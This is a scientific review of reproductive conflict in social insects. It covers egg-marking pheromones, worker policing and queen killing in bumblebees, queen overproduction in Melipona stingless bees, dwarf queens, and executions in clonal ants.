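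The mark indicates fertility rather than caste. Moore and Liebig found that fertility-linked compounds made up a median of 34.7 per cent of the hydrocarbons on eggs from queens with large colonies, 11.5 per cent on eggs from queens with small ones and 3.4 per cent on worker-laid eggs. Workers from large colonies destroy a young queen's eggs as often as they destroy worker-laid eggs. In Moore and Liebig's trials, these workers also attacked all nine unfamiliar queens from young colonies, but only two of nine from other large colonies.

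In the common wasp, the compound 3-MeC29 seems both to mark the queen's eggs and to make workers sterile (*Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, 2020). Egg marks need not have evolved for policing, though. *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant* (2026) reports that fire ant queens coat their eggs with a pheromone from the venom sac that attracts workers. Fire ant workers have no ovaries, so they lay no eggs to police.

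### What keeps the signal honest

A worker that could smell like a queen without being fertile might escape attack, and one that could copy the egg mark could rear sons undetected. Physiology makes both difficult. Insects put hydrocarbons into their developing eggs, and the proteins that carry them there also carry them to the body surface, so a female making eggs may be unable to avoid smelling fertile. In *L. niger*, juvenile hormone treatment affects both egg production and the amount of 3-MeC31.

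The 2020 wasp study tested this link by treating workers with methoprene, a chemical that mimics juvenile hormone. The treated workers laid eggs with more queen-like hydrocarbons, and nestmates were less likely to destroy these eggs within 24 hours. The same hormone therefore seems to control both fertility and the egg mark, which would make it hard for a worker to acquire one without the other. The link may take a different form in other species. *Vapor-phase (S)-methoprene alters cuticular hydrocarbons in the Argentine ant*, published in March 2026, reports that methoprene reduced the hydrocarbons with a single side branch by 19 per cent in queens, whereas the treated wasp workers put more of some of these compounds on their eggs.

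A physiological link between scent and fertility stops an infertile female from seeming fertile, but a worker can still become fertile and acquire the matching scent, a change that policing can make dangerous. Heinze and d'Ettorre describe experiments on the ant *Platythyrea punctata* in which researchers separated workers from the colony's established egg-layer and later returned them. Workers that had only begun to lay came back with an intermediate scent, and nestmates attacked them violently. Only the established egg-layer attacked workers that had become fully fertile during a longer separation. In another ant, *Aphaenogaster cockerelli*, nestmates attacked infertile workers that researchers had coated with a hydrocarbon typical of fertile females.

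Policing can help keep the scent a reliable sign of fertility, which in turn helps workers police. If fertile females already smelled different before societies evolved, the first workers to police could have used that difference, so neither policing nor the scent had to appear first in its present form.

The safeguards sometimes fail. In the "anarchistic" honeybees mentioned earlier, workers lay eggs that their nestmates spare, which suggests that these workers can copy the queen's egg mark or that their eggs lack whatever identifies other eggs as worker-laid. It is hard to tell which, because the mark was still unknown when *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals* (2009) reviewed the search for it. Esters from a gland near the queen's sting were one candidate, while differences in the eggs' hydrocarbons seemed to matter little to policing workers.

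## Why does restraint collapse late in the season in bumblebee colonies?

Colonies of the buff-tailed bumblebee (*Bombus terrestris*) live for less than a year. For most of that time, the workers rear the offspring of their mother, the queen, and lay no eggs. Then, while she is still alive, many of them start laying eggs, eating one another's eggs, and attacking each other and the queen, sometimes killing her. The workers are as closely related as before, so relatedness alone cannot explain the change.

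### The colony's year

A young queen mates, usually with one male, survives the winter and founds a nest in spring. At first all her eggs become workers, and the colony grows to about 100 to 300 workers. Some of her later female eggs may become new queens. At the switch point, she starts to lay mainly or only male eggs. Workers begin to lay eggs at the competition point, typically one or two weeks later. This starts the competition phase, which lasts until the queen dies. Workers can then rear a last batch of their own sons before the colony dies out, and only the young mated queens survive to the next spring.

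### What changes for a worker

Because the queen mated once, the workers are full sisters, and throughout the season they are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. But a worker loses less by laying late in the season. Early on, a worker who lays instead of working slows the growth of the workforce, and a smaller workforce will later rear fewer new queens and males. Her son may also displace a sister. After the switch point, the colony has little growth left to lose, and her son would probably displace a brother.

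Bourke and Ratnieks (2001), in *Kin-selected conflict in the bumble-bee Bombus terrestris*, proposed that workers wait to lay eggs until they have information that doing so serves their inclusive fitness. They would respond to the queen's male larvae in colonies where she switches early to laying male eggs, and to her signal to female larvae to develop as queens in colonies where she switches late.

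Hormone measurements fit the second part of this hypothesis. In *The effect of queen-worker conflict on caste determination in the bumblebee*, Cnaani, Robinson and colleagues (2000) found that five-day-old female larvae had the low juvenile hormone levels typical of future workers before the competition phase, but the high levels typical of future queens during it. So by the time workers compete to produce males, the colony's last female larvae are already developing into queens.

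The queen and her workers should disagree about when the colony starts producing new queens. Alaux, Jaisson and Hefetz (2005), in *Reproductive decision-making in semelparous colonies of the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*, argue that workers benefit if new queens appear as soon as the colony is big enough to feed them, because the workers can then start producing their own sons. The queen benefits from a delay, which leaves her workers little time to reproduce.

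### What sets off the competition phase?

The queen's switch to male eggs is a poor predictor of when competition begins. In *Regulation of queen-worker conflict in bumble-bee (Bombus terrestris) colonies*, Bloch (1999) found that the date of the switch accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation in when competition began, and in some colonies competition began before the switch. The start of queen rearing was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.79, which corresponds to about 62 per cent of the variation.

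Bloch also experimented on young colonies. Replacing the queen's eggs with male eggs made competition start earlier, and so did doubling the number of workers. But both changes also made queen rearing start earlier, so workers might have responded to the male eggs, the crowding or the larvae that were becoming queens.

Separating workers from the queen has a much clearer effect. Alaux, Jaisson and Hefetz (2004), in *Queen influence on worker reproduction in bumblebees (Bombus terrestris) colonies*, divided colonies with a screen that workers could cross but the queen could not. They glued wire to some young workers so that they could not cross either. The wired workers laid eggs earlier than workers living with the queen, even though they still met nestmates that had been with her. Alaux and colleagues concluded that workers regulate their own reproduction, perhaps by monitoring the queen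 or noticing larvae that will become queens.

In two experiments, Lopez-Vaamonde and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of the queen on worker reproduction and new queen production*, split each of 56 colonies into a half with the queen and a half without her. In every colony, fighting began first in the half without the queen. In the 26 smaller colonies, fighting started there after only two or three days, and laying followed about six days later. Nine of these colonies still had no fighting on the queen's side after 36 days. Moving workers or wax every day from the queen's side to the other did not restore restraint, so workers probably need regular contact with the queen herself or with her eggs.

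In most of the smaller colonies, the queenless workers laid eggs even though no new queens were developing, so queen rearing is not a necessary trigger. The close timing of queen rearing and competition could have a common cause, such as a weakening signal from the queen that both larvae and workers detect. This does not refute Bourke and Ratnieks, because a worker that has lost her queen has another good reason to lay.

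The experiment also gave little support to colony size as the cause. In one treatment, the queen's side ended with 62 workers on average instead of about 120, but competition did not start later.

If workers start to lay because the queen produces fewer eggs, removing her eggs should make them start sooner. Almond, Huggins and colleagues (2019), in *Queen Longevity and Fecundity Affect Conflict with Workers over Resource Inheritance*, tested this in 12 pairs of colonies. In one colony of each pair they removed all the queen's eggs until competition began, and in the other they took the eggs out and put them back. Just before competition began, workers in the colonies that lost eggs buzzed their wings at the queen 2.3 more times an hour than workers in the other colonies, but they did not start to lay any sooner. The queens had responded by laying more eggs, and their scent presumably still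 indicated that they were fertile, so workers may have received contradictory evidence about the queen's fertility.

Queens become less productive. Almond and colleagues found that queens laid fewer eggs per cell after the switch point, though this rests on 13 observations of five queens. They also seemed to lay less often (p = 0.051). The queen's presence is the best-supported influence on timing, but the experiments have not shown what changes in her, or in the workers' response to her, when a colony with a living queen reaches the competition point.

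### Who eats the workers' eggs?

Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, watched and filmed ten colonies during the competition phase. They recorded 187 bouts of egg-laying and 211 of egg-eating in 133.5 hours. On average, the queen laid 1.18 eggs an hour and the workers together laid 2.62, or 69 per cent of the total. Nearly all the queen's eggs were male at this stage.

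All the egg-eating took place in cells known to hold only workers' eggs. The queen ate 49 per cent of the eggs that disappeared, workers seen laying ate 28 per cent, and other workers ate 23 per cent. On film, 67 per cent of worker-laid eggs were gone within 20 minutes, and 4 per cent remained after two hours. In an incubator, 58 per cent of worker-laid male eggs hatched, compared with 61 per cent of the queen's, so low viability does not explain the losses.

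Zanette and colleagues estimated from rates of laying and eating that 6.9 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived. The estimate is rough because they recorded slightly more eating than laying overall and had to assume no survivors in colonies where this happened. In separate genetic tests, workers' sons made up 10 per cent of older larvae and 9 per cent of adult males. Since workers laid 69 per cent of male eggs, a 10 per cent share of the survivors implies that policing was 95 per cent effective, close to the 93 per cent from the behavioural estimate.

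Policing remains strong after restraint has collapsed. The queen of a large colony cannot stop her workers from laying, but she and the workers destroy most worker-laid eggs.

Many of the workers that ate eggs were also competing to reproduce. Of the 22 egg-eaters, 17 had active ovaries, compared with 36 of the 96 workers that had not been seen eating any. The ovaries of the other five may have been about to become active. Zanette and colleagues conclude that worker policing in this species began as selfish competition, since relatedness gives a worker no reason to prefer brothers to nephews.

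These workers spare the queen's eggs, and selfishness does not explain why. A worker making room for a son should eat a brother's egg (relatedness 0.25) before a nephew's (0.375). Tree wasp workers have reason to spare the queen's eggs because many are female, but in the competition phase of *B. terrestris*, almost all the queen's eggs are male. *B. terrestris* workers may be following a rule that evolved when sparing her eggs usually saved sisters.

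Workers can tell the queen's eggs from those of other workers, apparently by a mark the queen leaves on her eggs and on the wax cells around them. Zanette and colleagues moved eggs between cells and put the cells into other colonies. Workers destroyed all 24 cells that other workers had built and laid eggs in. They destroyed 50 of the 67 in which the queen had built the cell, laid the eggs or done both. Handling and the unfamiliar colony probably explain these high losses. When researchers returned a colony's own eggs to its own cells, workers destroyed only 9 of 27.

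### Bumblebees whose workers produce most males

In *B. terrestris*, the queen wins the contest with workers over who produces the males. Earlier genetic studies attributed about 96 per cent of males to her. The queen's share varies widely among other bumblebees, as the following estimates show. Huth-Schwarz, León and colleagues (2011) measured it in *B. wilmattae* and collected most of the other estimates in *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*.

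| Species | Workers' share of male production |
|---|---|
| *B. terrestris* | 4–10% |
| *B. ignitus* | 5% |
| *B. melanopygus* | 19% |
| *B. hypnorum* | 20% |
| *B. deuteronymus* | 30–50% |
| *B. wilmattae* | 85% |
| *B. atratus* | 90% |

The *B. atratus* figure comes from watching females lay eggs, so it may greatly overstate the share of adult males that are workers' sons. The same method would give a figure of 69 per cent for *B. terrestris*.

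The *B. wilmattae* figure is more secure, because Huth-Schwarz and colleagues identified the mothers of 115 males by their DNA. In each of the five colonies, four to eight workers had sons. At least four of the colonies had a living queen when the males developed from eggs, so the queen's death does not explain the result.

Relatedness does not explain it either. Average relatedness between workers was 0.68, only slightly lower than in *B. terrestris*. Two colonies had two fathers each, and workers mothered 62.5 per cent of the males in one and 96.7 per cent in the other. Policing may be weaker than in *B. terrestris*, or workers may lay far more of the eggs, but no one had recorded who laid eggs and who ate them.

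### Why lay if most of the eggs disappear?

Almond and colleagues estimate that 28 to 45 per cent of *B. terrestris* workers lay during the competition phase, at least twice the 14 per cent that the model predicts for full sisters without policing. In the tree wasp, where policing is about as effective as in *B. terrestris*, only 9 per cent of workers have active ovaries.

The model described earlier can account for this only if laying now does very little harm to the colony. Workers lay 2.2 times as many male eggs as the queen. If 28 to 45 per cent of workers lay these eggs, and each layer harms the colony as much as losing a worker normally would, then no worker should lay once policing is more than about 19 to 50 per cent effective. Policing was measured at 93 to 95 per cent effective, and at that level workers benefit from laying only if each layer does less than about 6 to 14 per cent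 of that harm.

This calculation depends on the share of workers that lay, which is uncertain. Huth-Schwarz and colleagues cite an older study of three colonies in which only 13 per cent did. At that share, the loss could be as high as about 30 per cent of a worker's normal contribution, which is still low. Bloch and Hefetz (1999), in *Regulation of reproduction by dominant workers in bumblebee (Bombus terrestris) queenright colonies*, found that ovary development was lowest in the competition phase, which suggests that dominant workers suppress it in others.

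Some direct evidence suggests that worker reproduction does little harm to the production of new queens. In *No evidence that reproductive bumblebee workers reduce the production of new queens*, Lopez-Vaamonde, Koning and colleagues (2003) looked for such a reduction and did not detect one. A worker may also gain more than the model allows. If her ovaries are already active when the queen dies, she can immediately start producing sons for the workers to rear.

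Workers that lay eggs in other colonies provide evidence about what restrains workers earlier in the season. Zanette and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Lopez-Vaamonde and others finding that some workers enter unrelated colonies and lay there before the residents do. Zanette and colleagues' own unpublished data indicate that these eggs are also subject to policing. Visitors and residents would therefore both risk losing their eggs, but only residents would harm their own siblings by laying. This suggests that relatedness, more than policing, restrains residents while the colony is growing, although workers that leave home may be unusual in other ways.

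Relatedness seems to keep workers from laying eggs only while laying would mean the colony raises many fewer of their siblings. Once that loss shrinks, workers lay even though they are as closely related as before and policing destroys more than nine in ten of their eggs.

### Killing the queen

Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe killing the queen as an extreme way for workers to escape her policing. But the workers then lose the offspring she would still have produced. Almond and colleagues compare this loss with the workers' gain by dividing the number of young queens and males she would have added by the number of sons workers could rear without her.

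Whether a worker benefits from the queen's death depends on the ratio of the queen's offspring lost to workers' sons reared in their place. If the queen would have produced both sexes equally, a worker's average relatedness to those offspring is 0.5, the same as to her own sons, so a worker who will be the mother of the males benefits when the ratio is below 1. For a worker who will not lay, the males are nephews, related to her by 0.375, so the ratio must be below 0.375/0.5, or 0.75. The queen is related by 0.5 to her offspring and by 0.25 to her grandsons, so she would do better to give up the nest only when the ratio is below 0.5. If the colony would lose 60 of her offspring but workers could rear 100 sons, the ratio would be 0.6, and all the workers would benefit from her death but she would not.

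If the queen now produces only males, the limits for workers double to 2 and 1.5, while the queen's stays at 0.5. The first limit in each case assumes that one worker is the mother of every male. It is lower if several workers are mothers.

To test whether workers gain from the queen's early death, Almond and colleagues removed the queens from 34 colonies at different times and let the queens of 24 others die naturally. The longer the queen lasted, the smaller the workers' share of the males. In the 17 colonies that lost their queens earliest, about 20 days after the switch point, workers always reared sons, which made up at least 35 per cent of the males. These shares are approximate because the researchers inferred parentage from each male's emergence date, not from DNA.

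Aggression comes mainly from workers with something to gain. In the egg-removal experiment, 32 per cent of the workers that were aggressive towards the queen before the competition point were later seen laying eggs, compared with 19 per cent of the others.

Relatedness can also affect whether workers kill their mother, the queen. Almond and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kevin Loope of the wasp *Dolichovespula arenaria*, in which workers killed the queen more often if she had mated only once. Workers in those colonies are more closely related to each other, so they gain more by rearing each other's sons.

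## What happens when larvae can choose to become queens?

A worker gives up most of her reproduction before adulthood, when she develops into a worker instead of a queen. In most ants, bees and wasps with distinct castes, adult workers control which larvae become queens by controlling how they are fed. Honeybee workers build a few large cells and feed the larvae in them royal jelly, while larvae in the smaller worker cells get too little food to become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen, which is enough for the colony to send out a few swarms a year, each with a queen and thousands of workers.

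In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees from tropical America, adults do not control which larvae become queens. Workers put food in a cell, the queen lays an egg on it, and workers seal the cell. Queens are no larger than workers and grow in identical cells, so the same ration can produce either. *Melipona* is therefore a natural experiment in what larvae do when nobody enforces their caste. The larvae "choose" only in the sense that their caste depends on their own development and not on how adults feed them.

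### The stable share of queens

The method is the same as for egg-laying workers without policing. Suppose a colony has n female larvae and a share y of them become queens. If one more larva becomes a queen, she competes with about ny sisters to head the next swarm. Her chance of winning is 1/(ny), and if she wins she takes a sister's place. She is related to herself by 1 and to a sister by rf, so she gains

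(1 − rf)/(ny)

Only n(1 − y) larvae become workers, so the loss of one lowers the colony's output by a fraction 1/(n(1 − y)). The colony produces fewer swarms, headed by her sisters, and fewer males, related to her by rm. She loses

(rf + rm)/(n(1 − y))

The gain and the loss are equal at

y = (1 − rf)/(1 + rm)

Here rm includes the adjustment for males' reproductive value, which is higher when workers are their mothers.

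| Fathers | Mothers of the males | rf | rm | Predicted share of queens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | queen | 0.75 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | workers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 10 | queen | 0.30 | 0.25 | 56% |

Fewer larvae should become queens when workers produce the males, because the colony then loses nephews, who are closer relatives than brothers.

The last row applies to the honeybee. More than half of its female larvae should become queens if they could choose, about 5,000 times the observed share. No plausible error in the model could explain a gap that large, so food control must account for nearly all of it.

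### What *Melipona* colonies produce

A *Melipona* colony needs one or two new queens a year, to head a swarm or replace a failing mother. It rears far more, and the surplus queens can neither work nor found a nest alone. Workers kill most of them soon after they emerge. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2004), in *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees*, compare the overproduction of queens, which reduces the shared workforce, to the overuse of shared pasture, where each herder gains by adding animals but all of them lose when the grass runs out.

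Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that up to 20 per cent of *Melipona* females become queens, which they call close to the prediction. Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, compiled data on 21 *Melipona* species and found an average of only 9.65 per cent, compared with 0.07 per cent in the honeybee and the stingless bees that rear queens in special cells. The simple formula therefore correctly predicts that unsupervised larvae produce a great excess of queens, but it overestimates the excess.

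Ferreira and colleagues traced the error to the simple formula's assumption that if 10 per cent of larvae become queens, the colony's output falls by 10 per cent. But a colony has to replace dead workers before it can grow. At the average rates they report, a colony of 1,000 workers rears about 45 female larvae and loses 24.5 workers a day. If every larva became a worker, the colony would gain 20.5 workers a day. If 10 per cent became queens, it would gain only 16, so its growth would fall by 22 per cent. If about 45 per cent became queens, it would stop growing.

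Let d be the number of workers that die for each female larva the colony rears, here 0.54. The revised prediction then simplifies to

y = (1 − rf)(1 − d)/(1 + 0.39rm)

Relatedness to males has less weight than before because existing workers keep rearing males until they die, even if no new workers replace them. With rf at 0.75 and rm at 0.35, the average for the eight species with enough data, the formula gives 10 per cent. The observed average in those species is 8.4 per cent.

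This is a good match, though less precise than it looks. Ferreira and colleagues built the model knowing that the earlier one had predicted too many queens, but they took the rates of building and death from field data and did not adjust them to fit. Those rates are uncertain. A worker could plausibly build anywhere from 0.041 to 0.058 cells a day, and that range alone moves the prediction from about 8 to 12 per cent. Allowing for all the uncertainties, Ferreira and colleagues put the prediction between 5 and 13 per cent.

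### Is the surplus a form of insurance?

*Stingless bee classification and biology (Hymenoptera, Apidae)*, a 2023 review, describes unmated queens as a reserve for quickly replacing a lost queen. Ferreira and colleagues reject this explanation for *Melipona*'s surplus of queens, because other stingless bees also lose queens by accident but rear less than a hundredth as many. The size of the surplus also counts against it, since at average rates a colony of 500 *Melipona* workers would rear about two new queens a day.

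According to Science News' *Lady MacBee*, genetic tests of *M. scutellaris* showed that surplus queens sometimes take over other colonies of the species. This should make becoming a queen more beneficial, since a successful invader displaces a stranger rather than a sister. However, Ferreira and colleagues put the share of queens in *M. scutellaris* at 8.2 per cent, no higher than average, so takeovers are probably too rare to affect it much.

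Certain termites also overproduce reproductives. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that when a colony loses its king and queen, many individuals moult into replacements, although the colony needs only one of each sex, and nestmates kill the excess. Termites are not haplodiploid, so this waste does not depend on the unusual relatedness of bees.

### Does relatedness explain differences between species?

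Nearly all stingless bee colonies have a single queen that mated once, so relatedness between sisters hardly varies. Wenseleers and Ratnieks instead tested the effect of relatedness to males. Across the four species they had data on, the share of females that became queens fell with each increase in the share of males produced by workers. They called this the first tentative evidence that kinship can reduce a tragedy of the commons.

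| Species | Workers' sons among males | Queens (2004 data) | Queens (2024 data) | Simple model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M. beecheii* | 1% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 20.0% | 11.3% |
| *M. subnitida* | 36% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 18.4% | 10.4% |
| *M. quadrifasciata* | 64% | 8.6% | 7.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| *M. favosa* | 95% | 5.1% | 7.8% | 14.7% | 7.6% |

The first column and the two predictions use the 2024 data.

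Four species can be ranked in 24 orders, so chance would produce the predicted one about 4 per cent of the time. That was already weak evidence, and in the newer estimates the species no longer follow the predicted order exactly. Across all eight species in the 2024 data, the rank correlation between workers' sons and queens is −0.29, and without *M. beecheii* it is close to zero.

The theory may still be right, because the expected differences are small and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the data are too imprecise to compare individual species. Queens also lay a higher proportion of female eggs in species whose workers lay more, which partly cancels the effect of worker reproduction on the colony's growth. The *Melipona* data therefore support the prediction that, without coercion, most larvae become workers and a substantial minority become queens, but they do not show that the minority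 shrinks as relatedness rises.

### Why killing surplus queens does not deter larvae

In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers and colleagues show why killing surplus queens does not favour *Melipona* larvae that become workers, even though eating workers' eggs can favour workers that do not lay. Egg-eating works because nestmates spare the queen's eggs, which puts workers' eggs at a disadvantage. In *Melipona*, every young queen comes from an ordinary cell, so there is no other kind of young queen for workers to spare.

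If 100 young queens emerge and the colony needs one, workers may kill 99 of them, but each larva that became a queen still had one chance in 100 of filling the vacancy. If workers killed fewer, she would have more rivals for it and her chance would not improve. In the model, the survival rate of young queens appears in both her own prospects and her rivals', so it cancels out. Workers could remove the incentive to become a queen only by killing every young queen, and then the colony could not swarm or replace its old queen.

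### Dwarf queens in *Schwarziana*

Killing can deter larvae from becoming queens in stingless bees that also rear queens in large royal cells. In some of these species, a few larvae in worker cells become small "dwarf" queens. Ribeiro (2006), in *Miniature queens in stingless bees*, lists nine species in which biologists have recorded them.

In *Working-class royalty* (2005), Wenseleers, Ratnieks and colleagues studied one of the nine, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, in Brazil. They opened 90 combs from 19 colonies and found 11,495 workers, 11 normal queens and 68 dwarf queens. Dwarfs made up 86 per cent of the queens, but only 0.6 per cent of females in worker cells had become dwarfs.

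The dwarf queens had a dry weight of 5.4 milligrams, about the same as workers (5.1) and far below normal queens (14.3), so they had become queens on a worker's ration rather than on extra food. Dwarf queens headed 12 of the 54 colonies examined (22 per cent), so they were not developmental accidents.

Dwarfs are much less likely than normal queens to reach that position. They make up 86 per cent of young queens and 22 per cent of reigning ones, while normal queens make up 14 and 78 per cent. A dwarf's chance relative to a normal queen's is therefore

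(0.22/0.86)/(0.78/0.14) = 0.046

or 4.6 per cent. Workers often hold normal queens in "prison" cells for later use but kill most of the dwarfs.

Wenseleers and colleagues credit this killing, together with the dwarfs' lower fertility, for the small number of larvae that try. Their own model suggests that killing is not enough. If N is the number of females in worker cells for each normal queen, no larva should become a dwarf when the effectiveness of killing is above

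1 − (rf + rm)/(N(1 − rf))

In the combs they opened, N was about 1,050. If the queen mated once and is the mother of the males, the critical level is 1 − 4/1,050, or 99.6 per cent. The measured level is only 95.4 per cent. At that level, the model predicts that about 18 per cent of the larvae in worker cells will become dwarfs, which is 30 times the observed share. The gap is similar to the one for egg-laying in the honeybee.

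Dwarf queens' lower fertility could close the gap. A larva is related to her own offspring by 0.5 and to a full sister's by 0.375, so she gains by displacing a normal queen only if she can produce more than 75 per cent as many offspring. From the live weights that Wenseleers and colleagues report, a reigning dwarf's ovaries weigh about 63 milligrams and a normal queen's about 95. If offspring numbers follow ovary weight, a dwarf produces only two-thirds as many, and the larva would do better as a worker. She might still do better as a dwarf when the colony has no normal queen ready, which would explain why a few larvae become dwarfs. But ovary weight is an indirect measure of fertility, and comparing how fast colonies grow under the two kinds of queen would be a better test.

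Honeybee larvae in worker cells never become dwarf queens. Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that such a queen could not lay enough eggs to sustain a colony of 35,000. Honeybee larvae also grow in open cells, where workers could kill a developing queen early.

Evolutionary history may explain the difference between *Schwarziana* and *Melipona*. Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that the ancestors of *Melipona* also reared queens in royal cells and later lost them. They suggest that small queens from ordinary cells first arose as cheats and became so numerous that royal cells were no longer worth building. If so, the loss of royal cells also removed the alternative source of queens that had made killing an effective deterrent.

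### Genes, food and chemical triggers

All this assumes that selection can adjust how readily a larva becomes a queen. In *Formação das castas no gênero Melípona (Illiger, 1806)*, submitted in 1946, the Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr proposed a more rigid mechanism, in which genes and not food determine caste in *Melipona*. In the best-known version of his hypothesis, a female can become a queen only if she has two different versions of each of two genes. Her mother, as a queen, has both versions of each gene, and her father has one. A daughter therefore has an even chance of inheriting two different versions of each gene, so a quarter of all daughters can become queens, whichever male the queen mated with.

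A fixed 25 per cent is well above the usual share of queens, so something must turn more than half of the eligible larvae into workers. Food is the likely cause. Kerr noted in an addition to *Formação das castas no gênero Melípona (Illiger, 1806)* that the share of queens fell to 3.45 per cent in winter. In experiments, underfeeding *M. beecheii* larvae halved the number of queens and overfeeding doubled it.

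The mechanism of caste determination is still unsettled. *Epigenetic modifications and their relation to caste and sex determination* (2017) calls a combination of genes and food the most widely accepted hypothesis, but nobody had identified the two genes at the time. *The genomes sequenced for the neotropical stingless bees Scaptotrigona bipunctata* (2025) still reports that biologists consider caste in *M. quadrifasciata* to be genetically determined.

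Kerr's hypothesis and the formula could both be true, because the hypothesis concerns how a larva becomes a queen and the formula concerns how many should. Mutations in other genes could make eligible larvae more or less sensitive to food, and selection would then move the share of queens towards the stable level. A two-gene system would conflict with the formula only if nothing could modify it, but the effects of food and season suggest that it can vary.

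Chemical triggers are a more serious challenge because they would return control to the adults. Some biologists proposed that *M. beecheii* workers add geraniol, a scented compound, to certain cells to make the larvae in them become queens. Workers could benefit if the extra queens invaded unrelated colonies and spread the workers' genes. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees revisited* (2022) tested both parts of this idea. Adding geraniol had no effect on the number of queens, contrary to an earlier experiment. Yirka (2022), in *Testing of Melipona beecheii stingless bees shows guards do not choose new*, reports that genetic markers showed every replacement queen was the previous queen's daughter, so there was no sign of invasion.

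Adult workers may still influence how many larvae become queens through the amount of food they put in each cell. Underfeeding larvae would reduce the surplus of queens, although rations small enough to prevent queens might also produce poor workers, because queens are no bigger than workers. Some of the 90 per cent of females that become workers may therefore do so because they are short of food, not because relatedness makes it worthwhile. Food shortage is unlikely to explain most of them, since overfeeding doubled the usual share of queens and most larvae would still become workers at that rate.

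## Can cheating arise among clones?

*Melipona* larvae compete to become queens because each is more closely related to herself than to her sisters. If the sisters were clones, with a relatedness of 1, the formula for the stable share of queens, (1 − rf)/(1 + rm), would give zero. The formula for egg-laying in a queenless colony, (1 − r)/(1 − r + cr), would also give zero. That formula assumes eggs are never in short supply, so zero means no worker should lay beyond what the colony needs.

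Clones also have no reason to police each other to favour closer relatives, because a worker has the same relatedness of 1 to the egg it eats and to the egg that takes its place. Kinship alone could reduce egg laying to very low levels among clones, whereas Wenseleers and colleagues concluded that only policing can do so when relatedness is below 1.

Some ants make it possible to test whether cheating can arise among clones, because their workers produce daughters from unfertilised eggs. Each daughter gets both sets of chromosomes from her mother and is nearly genetically identical to her. A worker that lays therefore adds workers to the colony instead of sons, and the difference in her relatedness to brothers and nephews no longer matters.

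### Attacks on extra layers in *Platythyrea punctata*

Every worker of the ant *Platythyrea punctata* can lay eggs, but usually only one per colony does, occasionally two. Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003), in *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant*, reported that workers police other workers. The violent attacks on returning workers, described earlier, are an example.

If the nestmates are clones, an attacker gains nothing in relatedness, so Hartmann and colleagues attributed policing to the efficiency hypothesis. Laying workers in this species do less work, and a second layer adds nothing if the first already lays as many eggs as the colony can rear. At a relatedness of 1, Hamilton's rule becomes B > C, so selection favors an attack whenever it adds more to the colony's output than it costs.

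Later work weakened this argument by showing that nestmates are often not clones. Colonies of *P. punctata* sometimes fuse, and *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence of more policing in genetically mixed colonies. *Policing and dominance behaviour in the parthenogenetic ant Platythyrea punctata* (2009) suggests that rare sex, genetic recombination or the adoption of foreign workers may help maintain the aggression.

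Even a little mixing of clones can give workers a reason to police based on relatedness. Suppose 10 per cent of a colony's workers come from an unrelated clone, and the established layer belongs to the majority. A majority worker's relatedness is 1 to the established layer's offspring but only 0.9, on average, to those of a random new layer. She gains 0.1 in relatedness by replacing the new layer's egg with the established layer's, the same difference as between a brother and an average nephew in a honeybee colony. Policing in *P. punctata* may still serve efficiency, but we cannot conclude from this species that efficiency is the only reason for it.

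### Executions in the clonal raider ant

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi* (formerly *Cerapachys biroi*), is a better test. Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues (2013), in *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant*, studied colonies on Okinawa. They never found more than one clone in a colony, and average relatedness between nestmates was 0.99. Workers recognised and rejected foreign ants, especially those from other clones.

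These colonies have no queens and alternate between two phases. For about 18 days the ants stay in the nest and lay eggs. The eggs then hatch together, and for about 16 days the ants raid other ants' nests for brood to feed to their larvae. During this foraging phase they normally lay no eggs.

Teseo and colleagues watched 11 laboratory colonies for 13 months and saw groups of workers drag single ants out of the nest, hold them down by their legs, and bite and sting them. The attacks could last for days and often killed the victim. Of 201 victims, 92.5 per cent had four to six ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop, while most attackers had two. Only about 5 per cent of ants in a normal colony have four to six.

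The timing of the attacks suggested that the victims had failed to respond to the larvae. Of 167 attacks with a known date in the cycle, 85 per cent took place in the foraging phase and only 5 per cent in the laying phase. The victims' ovaries were as developed as those of normal layers in the laying phase, while other ants with many ovarioles had inactive ovaries. In separate experiments, ants developed their ovaries when there were no larvae in the nest and suppressed them when there were.

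Genetic tests found no sign that the victims were a different lineage. In eight colonies, victims, attackers and other ants had identical genotypes at six to eight microsatellites. Two more colonies contained two genotypes that differed at a single point, but neither was more common among victims. So few markers could miss a mutation elsewhere in the genome, but Teseo and colleagues estimate that attacks affect 0.09 to 0.9 per cent of all individuals, which seems too many for new mutations to explain. They think most victims differ from other ants in how their genes are switched on and off.

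A follow-up study, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), found that active ovaries are not enough to provoke an attack. The attackers respond to something else about the victims' physiology, possibly their unusual mixture of surface hydrocarbons.

The executions therefore seem to correct mistakes rather than repress competition. Frank's model, in which policing spreads when r is less than 1 − c, predicts no policing at a relatedness of 1, because clones should not compete. But an ant can harm her colony without gaining anything, and removing her then benefits everyone who shares her genes, including her. Teseo and colleagues compare this to an immune system destroying cancer cells.

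Such policing also cannot lead to acquiescence in the usual way. Killing a worker who is genetically identical to her killers does not change the relative frequency of any gene in the colony, so selection within the colony cannot produce more restrained workers. Selection can only favour clones that make fewer mistakes or correct them better.

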